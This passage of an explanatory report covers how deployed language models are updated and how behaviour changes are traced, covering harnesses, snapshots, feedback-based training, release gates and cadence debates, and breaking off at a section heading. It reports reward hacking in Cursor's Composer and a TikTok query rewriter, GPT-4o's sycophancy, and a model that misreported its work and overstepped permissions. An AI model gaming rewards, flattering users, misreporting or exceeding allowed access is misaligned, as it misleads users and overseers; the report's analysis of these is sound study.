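# How often deployed AI models can be updated while behavior changes stay traceable and reversible

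## What changes when a deployed model is updated

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Companies offer these models to the public through online services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and the AI characters in Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp. After release, the companies keep changing these services to fix faults, cut costs and improve the answers, often with the help of user feedback. An update is any change to the model or to the software and instructions around it.

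Update cadence, or how often updates reach users, differs widely between companies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can give users of the code editor Cursor a new version of its coding model every five hours.

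An update may improve one behavior and worsen another. When updates are released in quick succession or together, it becomes hard to tell which one made a behavior worse.

### One message, several layers

Suppose a user types into a chat app, "Plan a week of dinners for two, no nuts." The message passes through several layers before an answer comes back, and the company can change each layer separately.

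Before the model reads anything, the harness, which is the software that manages the model's context, tools and settings, collects the material it will read: the new message, the earlier conversation, and perhaps a saved note about the user's allergy or the results of a web search. If the conversation has grown too long, the harness condenses it, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on October 30, 2026, the company made compaction run in the background by default in a service for developers who build agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). This update changed the harness without changing any model. Because the harness determines what the model reads, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together.

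The harness puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. In the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and in the API. OpenAI also used a system prompt update in January 2026 to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

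Routing, the choice of which model answers a request, can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include how often users switch models by hand. The model can also depend on the user's plan. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October 2026, it assigned GPT-6 Sol to Plus and higher plans and GPT-6 Luna to the Free and Go plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Two users' complaints about ChatGPT may therefore concern different models.

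The request also includes settings, most of which users never change. An important one is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic recommends a level for each Claude model and applies the model's default when a developer's request doesn't specify one. Changing a default therefore changes the service for everyone who hasn't set their own value. In January 2026 OpenAI lowered the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses, and in February it made another small cut.

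The message then reaches the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets these numbers, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. An update to the weights replaces the old checkpoint with a new one. The difference between the two is a very long list of numerical changes, which is harder to read than an edit to a system prompt and can change how the model handles dinner plans, legal questions and computer code all at once.

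The software and hardware that run a model can also affect its output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes: the type of chip, the version of its driver software, the compiler, errors that send requests to badly configured machines, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Some changes to this layer are meant only to increase speed. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers without changing the weights, according to its *Changelog*. Other changes alter the model's answers. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected how its software encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both model names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

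### Names that stay put and names that move

Developers who build on a model need to know whether they will get the same version tomorrow. A snapshot is a model version that the provider offers under a fixed name and intends not to change, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, whose name ends in a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version without the user changing anything. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model.

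A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, and that its name has no date because the company dropped dates from its names with that generation. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", but it moved that name to a newer model in August 2026 and again in October, so the name is an alias in the sense used here.

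Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant under a given name, but the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic that picks each token can all change. These infrastructure changes occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Anthropic says that if a previously stable snapshot starts to act differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

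A silent change is an update that a provider makes without telling customers or changing the model's name, such as swapping in quantized weights. Behavioral drift is any change over time in how a service under one name behaves, whatever the cause. For example, a service has drifted if it declines one medical question in a hundred in March and four in a hundred in June.

### From a thumbs-down to a new checkpoint

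Many updates to a model's weights begin with users' reactions. Some reactions are deliberate, like a thumbs-up or a written complaint, while others are simply what users do next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports experiments with five signals for Meta's AI characters, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Code editors provide more concrete signals. Cursor measures how often programmers accept its autocomplete model's suggestions. For Cursor's larger coding model, Jackson and colleagues track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

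These reactions cannot train a model directly, since most responses get none. On Meta's assistant, users gave a heart emoji to about 0.1 percent of messages, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report. They dealt with the scarcity by training a second, smaller model to predict the hearts. They took a million responses from real conversations, labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not, and raised the share of hearts in the data to 10 percent so that the small model would see enough of them. If *p* is the predicted probability of a heart and *s* is the label, training reduces the error

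−[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is large whenever the prediction is confident and wrong. The finished predictor can score any response, including one that no user has ever seen. That score is a reward signal: a number used in reinforcement learning to make some responses more likely and others less.

Companies rarely rely on users' reactions alone. Nie and colleagues found these reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so they based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of responses. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and training reduces −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. They kept two of the five user signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, to help select training examples. They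 consider how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open problem.

The training that follows is part of post-training, which comes after the initial large-scale training and shapes how a model behaves toward users. OpenAI describes first training the model on examples of ideal responses, then using reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Han and colleagues had their model write four responses to each prompt and trained it on the selected one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. One round took a day or two on 256 high-end chips.

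Changing the weight a company gives one reward in training can change several behaviors. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live comparison, the 0.1 version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the version without that reward, and the 0.3 version received 28 percent more. But helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both versions trained for hearts scored somewhat lower on safety. Optimizing too strongly for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

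A new checkpoint must then pass tests. An offline evaluation runs it on fixed tasks, without live users. For example, a team might give the old and new versions the same 500 algebra problems and compare the scores. Anthropic recommends keeping one set of tasks that the system already handles nearly every time, so that a drop in the score signals a fault. Offline evaluations are fast and repeatable, but they give false confidence when the tasks do not resemble real use. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each candidate checkpoint at length, to catch problems that don't show up in the scores.

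An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen users and leaves the others on the old one. If 1 percent of users get the new version for a week and abandon fewer conversations than the rest, the new version is probably the reason, because users were assigned at random. A/B tests are slow, and Anthropic estimates that a clear result takes days or weeks. A release gate is a set of checks that an update must pass before it reaches users.

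Meta and Cursor run this cycle very differently. At Meta, Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, eight of them after the public launch, and used seven-day A/B tests. Seven of those eight raised user engagement. Cursor's cycle, described by Jackson and colleagues, takes five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its offline evaluations and releases the result if it finds no significant regression. That schedule is too short for a week-long A/B test of each checkpoint.

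Cursor releases updates often to keep its training data on-policy, meaning produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Once the weights change, reactions to earlier answers concern responses that the current model might no longer give. Jackson and colleagues expect training on such data to be harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. For its autocomplete model, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

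### Three changes in one week

A hypothetical case shows why behavior changes can be hard to trace. On Monday, a company that runs a homework helper releases a new checkpoint that makes fewer algebra mistakes. On Wednesday, it adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. On Thursday, it lowers the default reasoning effort so that students wait less. On Friday, the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-down rises from 2 to 3 percent, and students report that the explanations skip steps.

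Explanations that used to show every step no longer do. This looks like a regression, a behavior that gets worse after an update. Any of the three changes could have caused it. Training may have rewarded the new checkpoint for shorter answers, the prompt explicitly calls for brevity, and with less reasoning the model may leave out steps that it used to work through. Two of the changes may also cause the problem only in combination. It is also possible that the model did not get worse, and that students on Friday have harder assignments and less patience.

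The quickest fix is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. Here the team would restore last Sunday's checkpoint, prompt and effort setting. That would also bring back the algebra mistakes, and the team would still not know which change to leave out next time. The team could instead reverse one change and keep the other two, but if it picks the wrong one, students will still have the fault all weekend.

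To choose well, the team needs attribution, which means establishing which change caused the new behavior. It might find, for instance, that explanations lose their steps only when the new prompt line is present. The team would first check whether chance could explain the rise in complaints. An increase from 2 to 3 percent means five extra complaints among 500 rated answers, which could easily happen by chance, but a hundred extra among 10,000, which would rarely happen by chance. The team would also need to know how the thumbs-down rate usually changes on Fridays, and which combination of checkpoint, prompt and effort setting produced each answer.

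Even complete records would leave gaps. Three changes, each either on or off, make eight combinations, and users saw only four of them: the old service, the new checkpoint alone, the checkpoint with the prompt line, and all three together. Nobody saw the new prompt line with the old checkpoint. The team can fill such gaps by ablation, which means removing one change and measuring how the behavior differs, for example by running Friday's service on the same questions without the prompt line. It also needs a frozen baseline, an old version kept unchanged for comparison, such as a working copy of Sunday's service. If the checkpoint turns out to be at fault, the team still has to search its training data and rewards for the cause. A school that built its own app on the service may have noticed the different behavior without knowing that the service had been updated.

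People disagree on how often a company should update a deployed model. Some favor small, frequent updates because small changes are easier to check and reverse, and fresh feedback exposes mistakes early. Others favor fewer updates, each of which must pass a check before release, because careful testing takes time and each version needs a stable one to be compared with. A third group thinks providers should keep fixed versions available and let users choose when to switch.

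The choice between them turns on five questions:

- How long does it take to tell a regression from noise?
- What happens to attribution when several changes overlap?
- Can developers trace a change in behavior to its cause in training?
- Can people outside the company detect a silent change?
- Can a company fully undo an update once people have used it?

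## The case for small, frequent updates

The argument for frequent updates comes from ordinary software and predates language models. Gene Kim, an early member of the research program DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment, now part of Google Cloud), recalls the older practice in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). A release could involve hundreds of error-prone manual steps and cause chaos despite careful planning, so teams dared to release only about once a year. Many teams have since moved to continuous delivery, which means they keep the software ready to release at any time, test every change automatically, and send changes to users in small batches.

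Problems are easier to trace when fewer changes are released together. If a company releases 16 changes at once and errors jump, any of them could be the cause, and rolling back the release also removes the other 15, which may be fine. If it releases them one at a time, the errors start after a particular change, and the engineer who wrote it probably still remembers how it works and can reverse it without removing the others. The company with the homework helper could have used separate releases to keep its algebra fixes and drop only the change that shortened the explanations.

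Releasing changes separately works only if the company waits long enough after each release to see its effect. At one release a week, sixteen changes take almost four months. If the releases are only an hour apart, the engineers may be as confused as they would be by a single bundled release.

### Finding one fault among sixteen

Engineers can still find a faulty change in a bundle by bisection, which repeatedly halves the set of candidates. To find one faulty change among 16, they run a version with only the first eight. If the fault appears, the faulty change is one of those eight. Otherwise, it is one of the other eight. Three more tests narrow the candidates to four, then two, then one.

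In general, finding the one change among *n* that caused a problem takes log₂ *n* tests, rounded up, so the number of tests grows slowly as changes accumulate. In Coelho's (2026) interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, the journalist Jennifer Riggins quoted Anthropic's figure of more than 30,000 code changes merged per day in September 2026. A week at that rate produces about 210,000 changes, and 18 tests would be enough to find the one responsible.

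Model weights are harder to bisect than code because a version with only half the changes takes longer to build. Removing eight edits from a program is often quick, but removing eight datasets from a training run means training again. One round of Han and colleagues' training took a day or two on 256 chips, so four such tests in a row would take four to eight days.

A company that updates its weights in small steps can avoid most of that cost if it keeps the checkpoint from each step. One checkpoint every five hours makes about 34 a week. If users report on Sunday that the model has become worse at something since Monday, the team can find the step where the behavior changed by running six tests on the saved checkpoints, without any new training. It would still have to find the cause in that step's data or rewards, but it would have five hours of data to search instead of a week's. For weights,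 this is a better argument for small updates than the comparison with code.

The arithmetic depends on several assumptions, including that only one change is faulty and that the changes do not interact. If there are two independent faults, both halves of the bundle may fail, and the team has to remove the first faulty change and search again for the second. If a fault occurs only when two changes are combined, it can disappear when the team separates them.

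Bisection over time also assumes that the behavior changed at a particular step. Suppose each of a week's 34 checkpoints lowers a score by 0.2 points, and the company's tests block a checkpoint only if it scores a full point below the previous version. All 34 pass, and the score ends the week 6.8 points lower with no single step responsible. Comparing each checkpoint with a frozen baseline from the start of the week would have shown a full point's drop by the fifth update.

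The tests must also be reliable. If each gives the right result 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises that to about 89 percent, but requires 12 tests instead of four. Each test also needs more answers to detect a smaller regression, and small updates tend to produce small regressions.

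### What surveys of software teams can show

DORA's latest survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, and it ran none in 2026 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). About 45 percent of respondents said their organization released code at least once a week, including 16 percent who said it released several times a day. The median respondent estimated that between 8 and 16 percent of changes degraded the service badly enough to need a fix or rollback, and 38 percent put the share above 16 percent. Recovery took less than a day for 57 percent, including 21 percent who needed less than an hour, but about 15 percent needed more than a week.

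DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. It sorted respondents into seven groups by eight measures, including software delivery speed, release stability and burnout. Two groups, together about 40 percent of the sample, were both fast and stable. Another 15 percent worked slowly and had stable systems and good products.

So both fast and slow teams can be stable. The survey cannot show that releasing more often would make a given team more stable. Teams with good automated tests may be able to release often because their software is already stable. Kim lists such tests, automated releases, and parts that teams can change independently as conditions for frequent deployment. DORA itself warns that its delivery measures describe what is happening but not why.

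Part of any link between release frequency and failure rate may also come from how the failure rate is calculated. If one of 16 changes is faulty, releasing them together produces one failed deployment, a failure rate of 100 percent. Releasing them separately produces 16 deployments, one of which fails, so the rate is about 6 percent even though the code is the same. Separate releases do have an advantage, because the other 15 changes can stay in place, but the drop in the failure rate greatly overstates it.

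The failure rate was a problem for DORA's researchers too. According to RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, it behaved like an outlier among the four measures DORA then used, and DORA revised its method in 2024. Many companies adopted DORA's "elite" and "low" performance tiers as targets, but the tiers described one year's sample and their levels changed from year to year.

There is less evidence on batch size itself. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, the newsletter writer Sev (2026) summarizes DORA as finding that teams that work in small batches have less friction and better product performance. Neither outcome measures how quickly a team traces a fault.

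More frequent changes can also make software less stable. In the 2025 survey, teams that used AI more delivered software faster but less stably. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to a larger volume of changes without strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. In its discussion of companies' internal software platforms, DORA suggests that people may respond to lower risk by accepting more instability when recovery is fast and easy. Easy rollback could have the same effect on a team that updates a model.

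All of this concerns code. System prompts and harnesses are similar enough to code for the comparison to be useful. The comparison fits weights less well, since even a small weight update can affect every kind of request.

### Why training favors fresh reactions

People who train models on user feedback have a reason for speed that ordinary software engineers lack. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the direction

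E[ *r*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) ],

where *y* is a response, *r*(*y*) is its reward, π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives that response, and ∇ log π(*y*) is the change in the weights that makes the response more likely. E is an average over the responses that the current model produces. Each response pushes the weights toward or away from itself in proportion to its reward, and common responses push more often than rare ones.

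If an older version produced the data, the average is wrong. The trainer can correct it by multiplying each response's contribution by π(*y*)/π_old(*y*), its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old version asked a clarifying question in 1 percent of cases and the current one asks in 20 percent. About ten of 1,000 old conversations would contain a clarifying question, and each of those would count roughly 20 times. A few unusual users could then skew the update.

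Leaving out the correction causes a different problem. Users may have liked the questions when they were rare, so the old data keep rewarding the model for asking more, even when it is already asking too many. This is one way that training on old data can overshoot, and Jackson and colleagues kept their data fresh to avoid overshooting.

Training on fresh, on-policy data, which is text the model already tends to produce, may also reduce forgetting, the loss of older abilities during new training, but it doesn't guarantee this. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how RLinf, a team that builds software for reinforcement learning, reproduced Cursor's method on a small coding model. The team updated the model on-policy but still chose very small training steps as a precaution, because larger ones might have made the model forget earlier learning. The team reports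 no measurement of forgetting.

Keeping the data fresh does not always require frequent releases. The trainer needs responses from the current model and a reward for each. When a reward model can supply the rewards, as in the work of Han and colleagues and of Nie and colleagues, a company can run many rounds of training internally before releasing the result. Frequent releases are necessary only when the rewards must come from real people reacting to the current version. Even then, a sample of users may be enough, and RLinf suggests starting with people who opt in.

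Jackson and colleagues argue that coding agents need real people. A company can imitate the computer on which an agent runs commands well, but the person directing the agent is much harder to imitate, and a model of that person adds errors of its own. This argument therefore supports fast releases only to the extent that simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones.

### Cursor's two fast cycles

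Cursor first applied this reasoning to Tab, its autocomplete model. Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Cursor trains each checkpoint on programmers' reactions to the previous checkpoint's suggestions. RLinf's reproduction counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses the Tab key, and as rejected if they make another edit or let ten seconds pass.

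Tab's cycle can be as short as 1.5 to 2 hours because Tab handles 400 million requests a day. At that rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in one cycle. Most services would need far longer to gather that much feedback.

The version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement was that they had fewer suggestions to reject. For example, if they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

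RLinf's own results are weaker evidence because it had too few real users to supply the feedback and used another language model to judge the completions instead. After training on about 3,000 Python examples, its 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. The experiment shows that this kind of training can raise a judge's score, but not whether programmers would prefer the suggestions.

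Composer, Cursor's larger model, reads files, runs commands and edits code over several steps, so a user's reaction is harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. When Jackson and colleagues described its five-hour cycle in March 2026, most interactions were still short enough for feedback to arrive within an hour of an edit. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and training needs large batches to make progress.

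Before each release, Cursor runs offline evaluations that include CursorBench, which the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as its own benchmark of real-world software engineering. If a checkpoint passes, Cursor releases it to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Cursor also ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5 behind Auto. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the tests or the number of checkpoints between the versions. The process appears to have improved Composer overall, but some individual five-hour releases may still have made it worse.

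The update cycle may have to slow down as agents take on longer work. Jackson and colleagues expect users to leave agents running and check on them only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished task instead of a single edit. If a task takes a day, a new checkpoint every five hours will arrive before anyone has judged the previous checkpoint's work.

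### Exploits as bug reports

A model trained on live feedback has many ways to earn reward without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. Cursor found two cases in Composer. The first involved tool calls, which the model uses to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained an invalid call, so when Composer was likely to fail a task, it could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call. Training reinforced that habit. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

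The second case was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it faced no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

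They argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real users have work to finish and get annoyed when the model cheats. Each attempted exploit thus acts as a bug report, and a company that updates every few hours can fix the problem quickly.

The argument fits broken tool calls fairly well, since a programmer notices when the agent fails to do the job. It fits the clarifying questions less well. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring revealed that problem, and only a company that tracks the edit rate can see it fall. The reward based on users' reactions was faulty and made the needless questions look harmless.

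GitHub had a similar experience with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then added other measures, such as how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. User feedback helped bring about this change, which supports Cursor's argument. But those users complained in words about suggestions that the acceptance data had counted as successes.

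Users do not report harms they do not notice. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read the data of other people, who may never have used Cursor. The programmer keeps the code and sends no angry message, so the edit counts as a success on both of the user reactions in Cursor's A/B results. Someone may discover the flaw a year later, after more than 1,700 further checkpoints at the fastest schedule.

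Users may also like a behavior that harms them. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's assistant to earn more hearts, and those versions did, but their safety scores fell. Because the feedback was favorable, getting it faster would only have pushed the model further in the same direction before anyone looked at safety separately. Cursor's argument therefore holds for faults that users see soon and dislike. To catch other faults, a company that updates quickly needs tests that do not depend on users' approval.

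### A weekly cycle in video search

A slower cycle can handle the same problem. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that TikTok retrained every week for over five months. The model rewrites search queries using the last video a person watched. For example, someone who has just watched a video about sourdough and searches for "how long to rest" might need results for "how long to rest sourdough before baking."

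Each week's training starts from the version in use and draws on a week of search records. The model writes 30 rewrites for each query, and the company's existing relevance model scores how well each rewrite matches various videos. Leaving out upper and lower limits, the basic reward is

(*P*^1.1 / *N*) × (*P* / *R*)^0.05,

where *P* is the average score for videos that users tended to click, *N* the average for videos they tended to pass over, and *R* the average for five random videos. A rewrite earns a high reward if it helps the search system separate the first kind from the others. Training then favors the two best rewrites over the two worst, provided that the gap between them is large enough. The rewrites come from the company's latest version without any need to show them to users first, so the data stay fairly fresh on a weekly schedule.

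Fresh data alone did not keep training stable. Under one common training method, which rewards only the gap between preferred and rejected rewrites, both kinds became less likely. The average log-probability of the preferred rewrites fell from −20 to −100 over 10,000 steps. With two added terms that kept the preferred rewrites probable, it rose to −10.

The release gate compares the new candidate with the current version on records from the following week, which neither was trained on. The candidate must improve all three reward measures: the full reward, the score for clicked videos, and their advantage over random videos. Four other measures must stay within set limits: the length of the rewrites, how often the length limit cuts them off, how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the probability it assigns to its own rewrites.

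Wen and colleagues added these four measures to catch what the reward misses, and during a pilot they caught a case of reward hacking. The model had learned to pad its rewrites with several possible meanings of the query. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to rewrites with the extra words, and because it scored only the first 30 tokens, any length beyond that didn't lower the score. The reward measures kept improving while the rewrites grew longer each week. No searcher could have reported this, because searchers don't see the rewrites.

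The team responded by adding a mild penalty for length and for hitting the limit. A rewrite that runs to 30 tokens and gets cut off loses about 3 percent of its reward. To isolate the penalty's effect, the team trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that reached the limit from 82 to 38 percent. All three reward measures also improved.

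Of the 20 candidates in the five months after the pilot, 16 passed the gate. One of the other four lowered the main reward, and three went outside the limits on the additional measures. In those three cases, the next week's training on new data did not reproduce the problem, so each failure delayed the update by only a week. The risk was also small because the rewrites add a signal to the search ranking without replacing the original signals, so search falls back to its earlier behavior if the rewriter fails.

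Training on users' clicks could still reward harmful content. When Wen and colleagues removed a filter that kept sexual and sensitive videos out of the clicked examples, the reward improved modestly, but the live system's rate of flagging content as unsafe rose by 0.5 percent. Training on clicks each week would have repeatedly strengthened the tendency toward harmful content.

Wen and colleagues chose weekly training because they judged that a query rewriter's usefulness fades slowly enough to allow it. A query rewriter works more with the meaning of language than a click-prediction model does, which may need to follow users' habits closely. Weekly training also avoids the engineering work of daily or continuous updates.

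Their A/B tests covered two launches that extended the rewriter to more stages of the search system, and both launches reduced the share of searches that people had to rephrase. The weekly versions went through only the offline gate, so the A/B results do not show how much weekly retraining added over leaving the rewriter unchanged. Similarly, Cursor's published A/B results show that Composer improved but do not compare five-hour updates with slower ones.

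## The case for fewer updates behind a release gate

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It had done well on automated tests, and early users had liked it, but within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

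This episode is the best argument for fewer updates. OpenAI had plenty of user feedback before the launch, and it showed that users preferred the faulty version. Only experienced staff who talked to the model at length noticed a problem. That kind of review is slow, so a company that can do it for a handful of updates a year could hardly do it for dozens a week.

### How OpenAI built the update

Each major update to GPT-4o began with small adjustments to the training process. OpenAI says it often tests many of these adjustments independently, combines them into a single model, and then evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information that ChatGPT carries over from earlier conversations) and fresher data.

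The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The total reward is

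*R* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wt*,

where *p* is the score from the primary signal, *t* is the score from predicted thumbs ratings, and *w* is the weight on the thumbs. In this made-up case the primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The primary signal still scores candor higher by the same margin, but training now makes flattery more likely. The switch comes at a weight of one third, so a fairly small adjustment near that point can reverse what the model learns.

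### Why the review let it through

OpenAI's review of a candidate model had four main parts:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Internal experts spent time with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks."
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at direct harms by malicious users, and also at answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide or health.
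- A small A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

For models that might have dangerous new abilities, OpenAI added checks for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and asked people inside and outside the company to try to provoke harmful behavior.

None of these launch checks specifically measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, which is unsurprising because a model can solve equations as well as before and still tell a user that a bad plan is brilliant. The safety evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants advice.

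A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it measured the same kind of thing that training had just begun to reward. A model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will probably do well on a test that counts such ratings. The test can show that training achieved its goal, but it provides little independent evidence that the goal was a good one.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new version raises satisfaction by one point in 99 percent of conversations and lowers it by 20 points in the 1 percent where someone in distress asks for advice. The average still rises by about 0.8 points. In this case the people in distress might not have complained, since someone may well give a thumbs-up to a model that has just endorsed their anger.

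Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good metrics. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

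How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about half of all candidates, a rule that let those doubts stop a launch would have blocked many good updates along with this one.

### Which problems can now stop a launch

OpenAI responded by giving the review more power to stop a launch. It committed to treating problems with hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop launches. It also committed to blocking a model based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

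These commitments limit how often a company can update a model, because hands-on review takes people's time. Suppose ten testers each spend three days with a candidate, or 30 working days in all. At five major updates a year, that is easily manageable. At 34 checkpoints a week, which a cycle like Cursor's can produce, the company would need 1,020 working days of testing every week, or about 200 full-time testers. A company on that schedule has to rely on automated tests and user reactions for most checkpoints, the two kinds of evidence that misled OpenAI.

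Supporters of frequent updates can also cite this case, because the update passed the release gate and real use exposed the fault within three days of the start of the rollout. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. The volunteer phase is meant to find such problems while putting fewer people at risk. However, people who sign up to test a chatbot may differ from those whom a sycophantic one would harm most, so the phase is only a partial substitute for general use.

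### A model that did not pass

In September 2026, almost seventeen months after making these commitments, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was deceptive. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the decision. The model had become less likely to give up on a task too early, but it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and at times used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

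Training that rewards finished tasks makes agents less likely to give up, but it can also make them more likely to overreach. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet and the file is locked. A lazy agent stops and reports failure, while an overreaching one finds an administrator's password in another file and uses it. The user probably wants the agent to try the ordinary ways of getting access and then ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when the work becomes difficult.

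Deception also hides faults from users, and a fast update cycle relies on their complaints. If an agent doesn't mention that it used the password, users may even approve of the finished spreadsheet. A company is more likely to catch a false report in a test where the evaluators know what the agent did.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model, as Beaumont (2026) says in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, or cancelled it, as Pearl says. OpenAI then published safety results for a different version, GPT-6.2, on November 17, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

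### What rule the gate applied

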